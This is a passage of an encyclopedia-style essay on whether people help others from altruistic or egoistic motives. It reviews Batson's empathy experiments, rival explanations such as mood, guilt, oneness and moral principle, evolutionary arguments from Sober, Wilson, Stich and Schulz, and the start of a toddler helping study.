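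Batson's explanation is testable. He expected the result before he ran the experiment, and it would have counted against his hypothesis if empathic concern had made no difference even when the shocks were mild. Without such checks, we could call people altruists whenever they helped and say that something outweighed their altruism whenever they didn't.

The experiment suggests that altruistic desire can be fairly weak, at least towards a stranger watched on a screen for a few minutes. Kant's man who goes to the theatre instead of helping a beggar may have the same kind of weak desire. The result also gives some support to Kant's complaint that sympathy is unreliable, since people who felt sorry for the victim still left when helping would be painful. It does not show that duty is more reliable, because the experimenters did not compare these students with people trying to do their duty.

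It also doesn't show how much pain the father would bear for his daughter. Batson and Shaw think people feel more empathic concern for those they are attached to, and their main example of attachment is a parent's love for a child.

### Janet, who wanted a friend

The students who watched Elaine had to tell the experimenter whether they would help. They may have felt that it would look especially bad to walk out on someone they were sorry for. Archer, Diaz-Loving and colleagues (1981), in *The Role of Dispositional Empathy and Social Evaluation*, had proposed that empathy leads to helping partly because people expect others to judge them. The same difficulty arose with Kant's grieving man, who might go on helping because he would be ashamed to let his neighbours see him do nothing.

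Jim Fultz, Batson and three colleagues tested this in 1986 by giving people a chance to refuse in secret. Women undergraduates read two notes from Janet Arnold, a first-year student from another state who was very lonely and hoped to find a friend. The experimenters told some of the women to read the notes as objectively as possible and attend to the techniques Janet used to get her message across. They told the others to imagine how she felt about what she had written.

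Each student then received an unexpected invitation to join a study of long-term relationships. She would meet Janet, and the researchers would phone occasionally to ask how the friendship was going. If she agreed, she had to say how much time she would spend with Janet over the next month.

The experimenters took care to convince half of the students that nobody would ever know if they refused. Janet's notes came in a sealed envelope, and the experimenters said that no one else would read them. The students answered questions about their reactions anonymously. They returned their answer to the invitation in another sealed envelope to a professor who had apparently not read the notes and so would not know that Janet needed a friend. If a student refused, Janet would not find out that the student had been asked.

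The experimenters gave the other students reason to expect that people would know if a student refused. They told each student that the experimenter would read Janet's notes and compare them with the student's impressions, and that Janet would hear of a refusal. They also provided no envelope for the answer.

If empathic concern makes people help only because they are afraid of what others will think, it should have made no difference when the choice was secret. These are the average amounts of time the students offered, on the experimenters' measure:

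| | Told to be objective | Told to imagine Janet's feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Others would know | 0.67 | 1.71 |
| Nobody would know | 1.29 | 2.44 |

Students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time whether or not anyone would know. The difference was 1.04 when others would know and 1.15 when nobody would, so it did not shrink when the students had no one to impress. Both groups offered more in secret, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they feared disapproval, though with so few students this may be due to chance. In a similar study, Fultz and his colleagues measured the students' empathy instead of changing it, and again those who felt more empathy offered more help in secret.

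This is good evidence that the link between empathic concern and helping does not depend on an audience. It is less certain that the instructions to imagine Janet's feelings caused people to help. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough repeated the experiment with 280 students in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation* (2024) and found no significant effect of the instructions on helping, though students who felt more empathy still helped more.

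A student who refuses in secret may still think badly of herself, so she may help to avoid that feeling. Other psychologists suspected that people help because they want to improve their own mood, feel at one with the sufferer, or want to follow a moral principle. The experiment with Janet does not rule out any of these explanations.

### Leaving the room without forgetting

The experiment with Elaine also had a gap. Batson had assumed that a student who left would soon stop feeling distressed. The psychologists Martin Hoffman and Harvey Hornstein questioned this in 1991. A student with little empathic concern may expect to forget Elaine as soon as she is out of the building, but a student who feels a great deal may expect to go on thinking about her. The high-empathy student could then have entirely selfish reasons for helping:

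- ultimate desire for peace of mind → belief that thoughts of Elaine will follow her home → desire that Elaine's shocks stop → changing places

The objection accounts for all four results. On this view, the low-empathy students left when they could because they believed that leaving would bring relief, while the high-empathy students helped because they believed that it would not. The objection is also quite realistic. Lincoln did not expect to forget the old sow if he left her, and the older Stanford entry asks whether you would expect to put your mother out of your mind if you had left her in grave distress.

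Batson had written in 1991 that the distress explanation was "almost certainly wrong." According to the older entry, however, the question would stay open until someone found out what high-empathy students expect to feel after they leave.

To answer the objection, experimenters needed people who felt empathic concern for someone but expected to forget that person whether or not they helped. In *Altruism or psychological escape*, Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009) describe two experiments in which they led some students to expect that a training session would erase their memory of a person in need, and others to expect that it would strengthen the memory. They also made some students feel more empathic concern than others. If high-empathy students help only to avoid being troubled by remembering what they have heard, those who expected to forget should have had no more reason to help than anyone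 else.

High-empathy students helped more in both experiments, even when they expected to forget. Unlike Lincoln, who could not have been sure of forgetting the sow, these students had been almost assured that they would forget.

The test depends on the students believing that a memory can be erased to order. Most people doubt this, and a student who privately doubted it would still have had a selfish reason to help. This is a fair objection to a single experiment, but other evidence counts against it. Batson's later chapter *Premature Release of the Prime* cites research suggesting that people in the original experiments did put the victim out of their minds once they had left.

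The first experiment by Stocks and his colleagues also gave Hobbes some support. It suggested that some people help in order to escape thoughts of another's suffering, and that this motive is independent of the one that empathic concern produces. Hobbes and Lincoln may therefore have been right about their own motives, though they would be mistaken to suppose that everyone who relieves suffering does so for the same reason.

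The current Stanford entry calls Batson's work on distress, together with the tests by Stocks and colleagues, a major advance, and concludes that altruism is a better explanation of how people behave in situations of this kind than the wish to end their own distress. Batson goes further in his chapter, writing that he could find no remaining plausible egoistic explanation, that nobody else had one either, and that "Our search was over." But Frank could rule out the concert only because he had thought of it, and by 2009 psychologists had spent more than twenty years thinking of other things a person who helps Elaine might want.

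## Rival explanations of the experiments, 1987 to the present

Batson's early experiments counted against the view that people who feel empathic concern help only to end their own distress. But these people might still help for their own benefit, to cheer themselves up, avoid guilt, or enjoy seeing another person's relief. From 1987, psychologists tested these motives one after another. Some critics argued that the helpers were neither egoistic nor altruistic, because they felt at one with the sufferer or were following a principle.

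### Helping to cheer oneself up

Seeing someone suffer makes people sad, and helping usually makes them feel better. In 1987 the American psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues proposed that this is why people who feel empathic concern help more:

- ultimate desire to feel less sad → belief that a good deed will cheer one up → desire to help → help

Batson's experiment with Elaine had not ruled out the possibility that students help in order to relieve their own sadness. A student who only wants to stop seeing Elaine suffer can leave the room, but the student may still be sad afterwards, and helping is one pleasant way to lift her mood.

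To test whether people help only to cheer themselves up, Cialdini's group gave participants a placebo and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while. People with that motive would have no reason to help if they thought helping couldn't improve their mood. Among participants who believed that their mood couldn't change, those who felt more empathic concern no longer helped more than those who felt less.

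But talk of a pill may make people think about themselves and forget the victim. Their empathic concern would then fade, along with any altruistic desire. Batson and Shaw thought that such a distraction had affected the 1987 experiments. In 1988, David Schroeder and four colleagues also tested the mood explanation and found no support for it.

A better test is to promise people a treat whether or not they help. If they only want to cheer up, they can wait for the treat instead of helping. Mark Schaller and Cialdini tried this in 1988 and claimed support for their explanation, though they admitted that the evidence was weak. The amount of help people offered fitted their explanation better than Batson's hypothesis, but the result was statistically reliable only when they took account of the time of semester, in an analysis they chose afterwards. The proportion of people who helped fitted Batson's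 hypothesis at least as well as theirs.

Batson and his colleagues reported two similar experiments in 1989. In one, students could take electric shocks in place of another student. In the other, they could give time to a young woman struggling to support her younger brother and sister after their parents' death. Students who felt more empathic concern helped more, even when they expected something else to cheer them up.

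Both sides now had supporting results, but some of the best evidence against the mood explanation came from Cialdini himself. In three later studies, published in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues also measured how sad and distressed people were. People who felt more empathic concern were still more willing to help after the researchers controlled for both feelings, though the link was weaker.

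### Guilt, pride and punishment by God

Bernard Mandeville, whose *Fable of the Bees* had provoked Hutcheson, argued that there is no merit in saving a baby who is about to fall into a fire. He wrote that letting it fall would "have caused a pain, which self-preservation compelled us to prevent." Part of that pain might be guilt. In the experiment with Janet, a student could refuse to help without anyone else learning of it, but she would still know that she had refused.

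Experimenters cannot switch off a person's conscience, but they can give her an excuse. In 1988 Batson and his colleagues did this in three ways:

- They showed students a form on which either five or only two of the seven people already asked had agreed to help. If most people had refused, a student could feel justified in refusing too.
- They let students work on a task that earned them raffle tickets, or on one that spared another person electric shocks. They told some students that most people preferred the kind of task that happened to earn tickets, so a student could tell herself that she had simply liked it better.
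- They told students that they could take another person's shocks only if they first passed a test. Some students believed that most people passed it, and others that most people failed.

In the last experiment, a student who only wanted to avoid guilt could volunteer and then fail the hard test on purpose, since nobody could blame her for failing it. Students with little empathic concern did worse when they thought the test was hard, but those with a lot of it did better, which suggests that they were trying to qualify for the shocks. In the other two experiments, high-empathy students still tended to help when they had an excuse not to.

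People might also help in order to feel proud of themselves, but in that case they should be pleased only if they did the helping. To test this, Batson's group led students to expect that they could easily save someone from shocks, and then told half of them that they would not get the chance. Some students also learned that the person would no longer receive any shocks. High-empathy students were about as pleased when the person escaped the shocks without their help as when they prevented the shocks themselves. Kant's cheerful helper would presumably have been disappointed not to help, because he wanted the joy he spread to be his own work.

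One egoistic explanation, still largely untested, is that students help because they fear divine punishment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, many people believe in a God who sees everything they do, and Batson's sealed envelopes would not hide Janet's request from such a God. To explain why empathic concern makes a difference, we must also suppose that students expect a harsher punishment for refusing someone they feel sorry for.

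Giving participants an excuse not to help does not rule out the fear of God as a motive, because an all-knowing God would know if the excuse was not their real reason. Batson had even studied religion and helping, and found that among his Christian participants, two common religious outlooks were associated with more helping, but apparently from egoistic motives. The helping associated with another outlook was consistent with altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it surprising that he did not test the fear of God as an explanation of his main results.

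Researchers could easily test whether empathic concern increases helping as much among people who do not believe in God as among those who do. If it does, fear of God cannot be the general explanation. Jasper Mayne asked Hobbes a similar question about his sixpence.

### The joy of seeing someone relieved

A person who doesn't care about pride may still look forward to sharing in the happiness of someone she helps. In 1989 K. D. Smith, Jack Keating and Ezra Stotland proposed that people who feel empathic concern help in order to feel this joy. The 1988 experiments on pride do not count against their proposal, since the joy can be just as great if somebody else helps.

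But people can feel joy at someone's relief only if they find out about it. Smith and his colleagues told some participants they would hear how their help had turned out, and others that they would not. If people help in order to feel this joy, empathic concern should affect helping only when they expect to hear. It affected helping in both groups. But a check on the procedure had failed, so the researchers regrouped participants by their reported empathy minus their reported distress. With the new grouping, empathy did not affect helping among those who expected no news. Batson and Shaw doubted that the new measure was valid, but they did not put much weight on the original result either.

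Batson and his colleagues ran three more experiments for *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). The first again varied whether helpers would hear about the result. In the other two, students could not help. They learned about a person in need and then chose whether to hear a second interview with that person or an interview with someone else. Before they chose, they read that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance that the person's situation had improved.

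If high-empathy students were seeking joy, more of them should have chosen the second interview as the chance of good news rose, but there was no steady rise. They were more likely than low-empathy students to want to hear from the person again, whatever the odds. There was weak evidence that low-empathy students preferred good news.

An egoist could reply that the high-empathy students wanted to end their suspense. This would explain why they wanted news of someone who was probably no better. It would not explain why people help when they expect never to learn what happened, as a parent does when she sets aside money to be used after her death. The results of the first experiment also fitted altruism.

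### Feeling at one with the sufferer

By 1997 Cialdini's group argued instead that people help those they feel at one with, and that empathic concern is mainly a sign of this feeling. They called such helping "nonaltruistic" rather than egoistic, because they thought the distinction between altruism and egoism does not hold when people no longer separate themselves sharply from others. Schopenhauer had thought that the identity of persons makes compassion possible, whereas Cialdini's group thought that a feeling of oneness makes it less than altruistic.

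In their first study, 90 students each thought of someone they barely knew, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative. They imagined that this person had just been evicted. Then they chose how much they would help, from doing nothing to letting the person live with them rent-free, and the researchers scored each choice by its cost. The students also rated their feelings. To measure oneness, the researchers asked them to pick one of seven pairs of circles, which overlapped more and more, and to say how far they would use the word "we" for themselves and the evicted person. The average scores were:

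| | Near stranger | Acquaintance | Good friend | Close relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help offered (0 to 8.3) | 1.20 | 4.13 | 6.63 | 6.89 |
| Empathic concern (1 to 7) | 3.04 | 4.36 | 4.21 | 4.50 |
| Oneness (1 to 7) | 1.52 | 3.16 | 4.52 | 4.57 |

Cialdini and colleagues found that help correlated more strongly with oneness (0.76) than with empathic concern (0.45). When they considered both together, oneness by itself accounted for 30% of the variation in help, and empathic concern for less than half of one per cent. They found the same pattern in two more studies, with 74 and 263 students, in which the help needed ranged from making a phone call to finding a home for orphaned children. The pattern also held among students who had thought only of near strangers.

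Nobody in these studies actually helped anyone. Cialdini's group replied that their results on empathic concern matched those of experiments with real opportunities to help. This is somewhat reassuring, but a student who imagines that her sister has been evicted may be reporting what she thinks sisters should do. The circles may also measure only how close the two are, and nobody doubts that closeness is one reason people take each other in.

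The more basic problem is that rating a person as similar to oneself, or choosing overlapping circles, does not show a belief that one *is* that person. May's objection about Hutcheson's farmer applies here too. A mother who was unsure whether she or her son had the fever might take the medicine herself, but mothers don't do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a related point with the example of Sophia, who at 30 saves for her old age. She may be very different at 70, but the saving is self-interested because she will still be the same person. My twin may be very like me, but if I want her to be well, I want someone else's good.

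Cialdini's group accepted most of this. They wrote that if one friend stubs a toe, the other may wince for her but does not feel a pain in the toe. But then the one who winces knows whose toe hurts. If she wants the pain to stop for her friend's sake, her desire is altruistic, however close she feels. Feeling close may cause her desire without being what she desires, just as a man may come to care about a neighbour because he enjoyed her stories.

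Their claim that empathic concern has no effect of its own on helping could be true even if nobody confuses herself with anyone else. Batson and five colleagues responded to it in the same year. They used the circles, a rating of how similar the other person was, and a comparison of how participants described themselves and the other person on a list of traits. In two experiments that avoided what they saw as faults in Cialdini's method, empathic concern still increased helping.

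Cialdini's group argued in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping* that Batson had not measured the alternatives properly, and that empathic concern leads at best to superficial help. Offering to take electric shocks for Elaine was not superficial, but they could answer that the students most willing to do so had read that she shared their values, which might have made them feel at one with her.

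A later experiment better distinguished two explanations of why we feel for strangers. If we feel for them because we see ourselves in them, students should feel most for other students. Batson suspected instead that we extend to strangers the tenderness parents feel for their children. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) describes how he and three colleagues asked undergraduate women to read a proposed article for their university newspaper. The women felt more empathic concern when the one in need was a child, a dog or a puppy than when it was a fellow student. Similarity probably doesn't explain this difference, since few of the women can have thought they had more in common with a puppy than with a fellow student.

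Cialdini's group also objected that Batson had tested egoistic motives one at a time. Guilt might move people in one experiment and sadness in another, so ruling out a single motive in each would prove little. This is a good reason to measure several motives at once, as Cialdini's group did. But if several selfish motives were adding up, removing one should usually have reduced helping among high-empathy students. It seldom did, so an egoist has to suppose that the remaining selfish motives were enough each time.

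### Larger studies since 2018

Most of these experiments were small, and psychologists have since failed to reproduce many results from small studies. In 2018 William McAuliffe and three colleagues published *Digital Altruists*, a study of 680 people online. They had preregistered it by recording their plans before they collected the data. People who felt more empathic concern for a person in distress offered that person better support, and feelings of oneness and self-centred emotions did not explain this link.

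According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, McAuliffe's group judged the results "unambiguously supportive" of the link between empathic concern and helping. The study did not test the further link to an altruistic desire. It did not give participants an easier way to satisfy a selfish motive, as Batson had done when he let students leave Elaine, so they may ultimately have wanted something for themselves.

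The study also cast doubt on a method Batson had often used. Telling people to imagine a sufferer's feelings did not clearly increase their empathic concern, but telling them to stay objective reduced it. McCullough (2019), in *Empathy*, explains why earlier researchers could have missed this. They had usually compared people given these two instructions, with no group that received neither, so they could see a difference in empathy but not which instruction had produced it.

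In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (2020), McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and two colleagues combined the results of earlier experiments and reached much the same conclusion. Janet's sympathetic readers may therefore have felt roughly what they would have felt anyway, while the others held back. This may help explain why McCauley and colleagues found in 2024 that the instructions had no significant effect on helping. The 2020 conclusion does not weaken the case for altruism, and it suggests that concern is a common response to a stranger in need, at least among people who take part in such experiments.

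Law et al. (2026) compared 65 people who had donated organs to strangers, 119 effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their charitable gifts, and 176 people from the general population. The donors tended to have more empathy, and the effective altruists tended to have greater reasoning ability. Empathy and reasoning ability independently predicted more impartial and effective helping. The study did not measure ultimate desires, but a person who reasons her way to helping may be acting on a principle.

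### Principle, norm and habit

A student might take Elaine's place because she thinks it unfair for a frightened person to get all the shocks. She ultimately wants things to be done fairly. Batson calls this motive principlism, an ultimate desire to uphold a moral principle. Like that of the man who returned a book because he had promised to, her motive is neither egoistic nor altruistic.

Principlism resembles Kant's motive of duty, but Batson and Kant divide motives differently. Batson asks only what a person ultimately wants. He would call her a principlist if she wants to do right and helps her neighbour as a means to that, and an altruist if she ultimately wants her neighbour to be happy. But Kant's dutiful person, as Korsgaard reads him, makes her neighbour's happiness her end, so finding an altruistic desire in her would not rule out that she was acting from duty.

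Batson did not design his experiments on empathic concern to rule out the possibility that people help out of principle. A student who thinks she has a duty to help Elaine can't fulfil it by leaving the room, and neither secrecy nor a poor excuse will cancel it, so we should expect her to behave much as an altruist would. It is less clear why empathic concern would make her help more, since a duty to help doesn't depend on feeling sorry for someone. A Kantian could answer that sympathy helps her notice how badly Elaine needs help, and that her sense of duty then moves her to act.

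One of Batson's 1988 experiments gives some evidence against this answer. Students named the colours in which words appeared while they were deciding whether to help a young woman whose parents had died. People are slower to name the colour of a word connected with what they are thinking about. High-empathy students who helped were slower on words connected with the woman's troubles, such as "loss" and "adopt", but not on a group of words that included "duty", "oblige", "guilt" and "shame", so they seem to have been thinking about her. But the researchers treated duty and guilt as one group, and Kantians such as Baron say that a person can act from duty without having it in mind.

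Stronger evidence comes from a case in which sympathy and fairness conflict. In 1995 Batson and three colleagues told students about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a drug that would make her more comfortable. The students could move her ahead of other children who needed it more or had waited longer. About a third of those who had tried to stay objective did so, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings. This shows that sympathy is not just a sense of fairness, since a reminder of what is fair would not have led them to move her ahead. It also shows that sympathy can go wrong, as it did for Herman's man who helped the art thief.

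Fairness is only one of the rules people follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that every culture has many norms, on everything from gifts to table manners, and that some psychologists think people want to comply with them for their own sake. A student might take Elaine's place because she thinks one should agree to reasonable requests. According to the entry, defenders of altruism "have not even begun" to rule out such explanations.

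There are so many norms that a kind act can nearly always be matched to one after the event. To offer a serious rival explanation, one would have to name the norm and say when a person could satisfy it without relieving the sufferer. In the experiment with the qualifying test, a student who thinks she should *offer* to help has satisfied that norm once she volunteers, yet high-empathy students tried harder when the test was difficult. This counts against a norm of offering, though perhaps not against a norm of doing one's best.

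Feelings other than empathic concern can also make people more helpful. Farrelly and Bennett found in *Empathy leads to increased online charitable behaviour when time is the currency* that both empathy and anger led people to spend longer on a website where their efforts earned rice for charity. An angry person may want justice more than she wants anyone to be better off, so we cannot conclude that a feeling produced an altruistic desire just because it increased helping.

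Some help may not come from any ultimate desire. In 2015 Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett argued that people sometimes help out of habit, because helping brought rewards in the past, and sometimes from inborn tendencies that helped their ancestors to reproduce. A man who holds a door open without thinking may have no goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that egoism would then be false. But if egoism is a claim about ultimate desires, an action that comes from no desire is not a counterexample to it. Habit also seems a poor explanation of the experiment with Elaine, since few people have taken electric shocks for strangers before.

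### Tossing a coin

Batson studied principle more directly in experiments that began in 1997. Each student had to assign one task to herself and another to a second student, whom she would not meet. One task gave a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and earned nothing. The second student would think the assignment was due to chance. About four in five students gave themselves the better task, though hardly any of them said afterwards this was the most moral thing to do.

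In another version, the experimenters gave the students a coin and mentioned that most people thought tossing it would be fair. About half of them tossed it, in private. About nine in ten students got the better task, whether or not they tossed the coin. Honest tosses would have given it to about half of those who tossed. The result was similar when the experimenters labelled the sides of the coin to prevent confusion about who had won. Students who had tossed the coin also thought they had decided more morally than those who hadn't.

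Batson called this moral hypocrisy, the desire to appear moral, if possible even to oneself, without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. This fits Kant's view that "the dear self" is found everywhere in people's motives.

But about one in five of the people who tossed the coin may have been honest, so the figures do not show that all of them were hypocrites. If some obeyed the coin and the rest kept the better task whatever it showed, those who obeyed would have got the worse task half the time. About one in ten of those who tossed got the worse task, so about one in five would have obeyed. The groups were small, so this is only a rough estimate.

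In a later version, students made the decision in front of a mirror, and those who tossed the coin gave the better task away about half the time. The mirror may have reminded them of their principles. It may also have made it harder for them to cheat and still think well of themselves.

Imagining oneself in the other person's place, as many moral teachers have recommended, had mixed results. Batson, Lishner and colleagues, in *As you would have them do unto you* (2003), found that it did little to make the choice between the two tasks fairer. Students who imagined the *other person's* feelings were more likely to give that person the better task. This was generous but no fairer than keeping it, since both students had an equal claim. In a second experiment, where students began with a large advantage over the other person, imagining themselves in that person's place made them more willing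 to share.

In 2011 Batson concluded that there was "no clear empirical evidence" that upholding justice or any other moral principle is an ultimate goal, and no clear evidence that it isn't. The coin experiments could hardly have settled the matter. A student who only wants to look fair can toss the coin and ignore the result, so one who obeys it probably wants more than to look fair to others. But she may obey it to avoid feeling guilty about cheating. To find out, an experimenter would have to give her a good excuse for ignoring the result, as Batson had given people excuses for not helping, and see whether she obeyed it anyway.

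A student who cheated may still care about fairness for its own sake but care more about the raffle, so the cheating is not clear evidence against principled motivation either. Batson gave a similar explanation for people who felt sorry for a victim but would not take painful shocks, and he should accept it here too. But caring more about the raffle does not explain why students who meant to keep the better task tossed the coin at all, and hypocrisy is the better explanation in their case.

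### Looking for motives in the brain

When behaviour leaves a motive uncertain, brain activity might reveal it. Grit Hein and four colleagues tested this idea in *The brain's functional network architecture reveals human motives* (2016). They scanned people's brains while they divided money between themselves and a partner. To arouse empathy, they had some participants watch the partner receive painful shocks. To arouse a wish to return a favour, they had others see the partner give up money to spare them shocks.

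The two groups could make the same generous choice for different reasons. The researchers could not identify a person's reason from activity in the brain regions they examined, but they could use the way those regions influenced each other to predict with high accuracy whether they had aroused empathy or a wish to reciprocate. They also found that mostly selfish people became more generous after the researchers aroused empathy, but not after a partner had done them a favour.

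This is useful evidence that people can perform the same act of kindness from different motives. But Hein's group inferred each participant's motive only from what they had shown that participant. Some people in the empathy group, who had seen their partner in pain, may have given money for the partner's sake, and others to feel less bad about what they had seen. To tell these people apart by their brain connections, the researchers would first need people whose ultimate desires they already knew, and they could identify those people only by the kind of experiment Batson had been doing since 1981.

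## Evidence from evolution and early childhood, 1998 to the present

It is hard to infer people's ultimate desires from their behavior or brain activity. In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, who had found the flaw in Butler's argument about pleasure, considered Batson's experiments inconclusive and instead asked which ultimate desires natural selection was likely to have given us. Some years later, psychologists began to test whether children who can barely talk will help a stranger, since children that young have had little chance to learn that kindness is rewarded.

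### What biologists mean by altruism

In biology, an organism behaves altruistically if it lowers its own fitness and raises another's. Fitness is roughly a measure of how many descendants an organism will have. This definition does not mention desires, so even a plant could be an altruist, as Stich (2006) points out in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*.

The father who sits up with his sick daughter may want her to get well for her own sake, which is an altruistic desire. But nursing her is not normally altruism in the biologist's sense, because a man whose children survive tends to leave more descendants. If he had adopted her, nursing her might leave him with fewer, yet he could want the same thing for her. If a man is so busy running an orphanage that he never has children of his own, his behaviour is altruistic in the biologist's sense, even if he does it for fame and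 his ultimate desire is for his own good.

Some writers have overlooked this difference and concluded that evolution rules out real kindness. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." May answers such arguments with the example of thirst. We may want water only because this desire helped our ancestors survive and pass on their genes, but we want water, not to pass on our genes. Similarly, the father may love his daughter because loving fathers left more descendants, without caring how many descendants he leaves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, a genetic disposition to have altruistic desires will evolve if it spreads the genes behind it better than rival dispositions spread theirs.

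### Why selection might favour parents who care

Human children need a lot of help for many years, and parents who don't provide it are unlikely to have grandchildren. Sober and Wilson therefore assumed that selection had given parents some desire that leads them to help. They compared two kinds of parent. The first ultimately wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, but she feels good when her children do well and bad when they don't. The second also wants her children to do well for their own sake.

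Both parents may do the same things for their children, so Sober and Wilson looked at what prompts them to act. They used marine bacteria as a model, as *Altruistic Motivation Beyond Altruistic Desires* (Mendonca Junior, 2023) explains. Oxygen is poisonous to these bacteria, and deeper water contains less of it. One mechanism detects oxygen and makes the bacterium swim away from it. Another uses the earth's magnetic field to guide the bacterium downwards. The magnetic mechanism is likely to be less reliable, because depth is an imperfect guide to oxygen levels. A bacterium with both mechanisms would do better still, as long as they do not usually fail together.

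Selection can favour a mechanism only if it is available, meaning that some members of the population already have it. It then tends to favour mechanisms that produce the useful behaviour reliably and use energy efficiently. Sober and Wilson thought the two kinds of parent were equal in availability and efficiency. Even a hedonist wants her children to do well, as a means to her own pleasure, so altruism only required this existing desire to become ultimate. Whichever parent needed a few more beliefs and desires should use hardly any more energy. Selection would therefore favour one kind over the other only if it was more reliable.

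Stich sets out the steps in more detail than Sober and Wilson did. Suppose that a baby is hungry, and that its mother helps only in order to end her own distress:

- ultimate desire to be free of pain → distress at the baby's hunger → awareness of the distress and its cause → belief that feeding the baby will end it → desire to feed the baby → feeding

A mother with an altruistic desire needs fewer steps:

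- ultimate desire to do what helps the baby → belief that the baby is hungry → desire to feed the baby → feeding

The hedonistic mother may know that her baby is hungry and still not feed it. She may be too exhausted to feel distressed, or she may feel dreadful and blame it on lack of sleep. She may also decide that a drink would make her feel better sooner than feeding the baby would.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that feeling distress, recognising its cause and expecting relief each work 95 times in 100, independently of each other. Then the hedonistic mother feeds the baby about 86 of every 100 times she knows it is hungry (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86). If an altruistic desire also works 95 times in 100, a mother with both motives fails to feed the baby less than once in 100 times, because both motives must fail (0.05 × 0.14 = 0.007). But this assumes the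 two motives fail independently, and a mother too tired to feel distress may also be too tired to care much about the baby.

Sober and Wilson added that the hedonistic mother has to enjoy seeing her child do well more than she enjoys other things, such as chocolate ice cream, or she may neglect the child.

Their best argument is about learning. People usually give up a means that keeps failing, as when they stop going to a restaurant after several bad meals. If a mother looks after her baby only because she expects to feel better, then after a month of broken nights she might conclude that she was wrong, and so lose her reason to keep looking after the baby.

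### Stich's stubborn assumption

Stich accepts that feelings sometimes fail and have to be of the right strength, but he notes that the same is true of fear. We could have evolved an ultimate desire to protect ourselves whenever we believe we are in danger. Instead, we evolved to feel fear, and a tiger on the path frightens us far more than the thought of stubbing a toe as we run. If natural selection could make fear work, it could have done the same with a parent's distress. Stich also does not think that two motives must be better than one, because backups have disadvantages, which may be why people have only one heart.

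Stich considers the argument about learning original and powerful, but he has an answer to it. Ordinary beliefs change when we get new evidence, but people also have belief-like states that hardly change. According to the linguist Noam Chomsky, for example, we speak by following grammatical rules that most of us could not state, and if we form mistaken beliefs about those rules, we go on speaking as before. Parents might have a similarly fixed assumption that they will feel bad unless they help their children. A mother with this assumption would go on wanting to help however often helping failed to make her feel better. She would help as reliably as an altruist, but Stich would call her desire to help instrumental, because she wants to help only to avoid feeling bad.

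So Sober and Wilson have not shown that selection would prefer altruistic parents. But the mother in Stich's example is a strange sort of egoist, because her desire to help survives whatever she learns about her own feelings, whereas the desire to go to an espresso bar disappears when we learn that the bar has closed. Batson could not have distinguished her from an altruist with his method, because he changed what people believed about how they could feel better, and her assumption does not respond to such beliefs. Stich does not claim that real parents are like this, only that evolutionary theory does not rule this out. He later argued, in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, that even if people have altruistic desires, there may be no purely evolutionary explanation of them.

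### The cost of thinking about it

The philosopher Armin Schulz (2013), in *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither*, also thought that the debate about reliability had stalled, because selection can shape egoistic minds to produce helpful behaviour too. He therefore compared egoistic and altruistic minds by how much thinking each requires. Schulz (2016), in *Altruism, egoism, or neither*, argued that these differences often create evolutionary pressure against pure egoism.

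A mother who has to work out whether helping her child will benefit her uses up attention and concentration. If she simply wants to help when she sees the child in need, she can use them for something else. Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, stress how hard this calculation can be. Whether it benefits an animal to help another depends on how closely they are related, how likely the other is to return the favour, and whether others punish those who refuse. No animal can calculate all this, so animals need shortcuts, and "help offspring in need" is a good one.

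Schulz's argument is plausible for new or unusual needs, but weaker for daily care. A hedonistic mother who has fed her baby a thousand times can rely on habit, which is also a shortcut, rather than work out each time that feeding it will make her feel better.

Mendonca Junior objects that altruistic parents would help too much. A child can cry as if it were starving when it only wants a little more, and a parent who responds to every sign of need is easy to exploit. In a famine, a mother who eats the last of the food herself may survive to have more children. Schulz replies that neglecting a child in need is usually worse for parents than helping one who could have managed. He also thinks an altruistic parent may let one child go without for the sake of the others. Mendonca Junior answers that a parent who rations help so carefully has to do the kind of complicated thinking that Schulz wanted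 to avoid.

This objection assumes that a parent who has an altruistic desire always acts on it. She may want the baby to eat for its own sake but want even more to eat herself, just as Batson's students wanted the victim spared but often would not take severe shocks to achieve it. Mendonca Junior argues that she would then need a mechanism to decide between her two ultimate desires, whereas a hedonist can ask which action promises more pleasure. But the stronger desire may win without such a mechanism, as it may have done when Kant's man chose the theatre over the beggar. Resolving the conflict this way might still use some energy, and another critic, Lemos, suggested in 2004 that altruistic desires might need a separate brain system. Nobody has shown that either disadvantage is large enough to matter.

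The evolutionary argument therefore gives some reason, though not a strong one, to expect altruistic desires in parents, and less reason to expect them in people who help strangers.

### Toddlers who pick things up

Experiments with toddlers make it hard to believe that children always care about others only as a way to get rewards and avoid punishment. An old argument for egoism is that they do, because they have to learn to be kind, and we teach them by rewarding them for sharing and scolding them for snatching. May thinks children sometimes care about others only for these reasons, but that egoists need this to be true always.

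In 2006 the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 children aged 18 months. An adult the children hardly knew ran into ten different problems. For example, he dropped a clothespin while hanging up washing and could not reach it, or bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet while trying to put away magazines. He did not ask the children for help or thank them for it.

Each task had a control in which something similar happened but the adult did not need help. For example, he threw the clothespin on the floor on purpose, or bumped into the cabinet doors while trying to put the magazines on top of the cabinet. If the children just liked picking things up or opening doors, they should have done so equally often in the controls.

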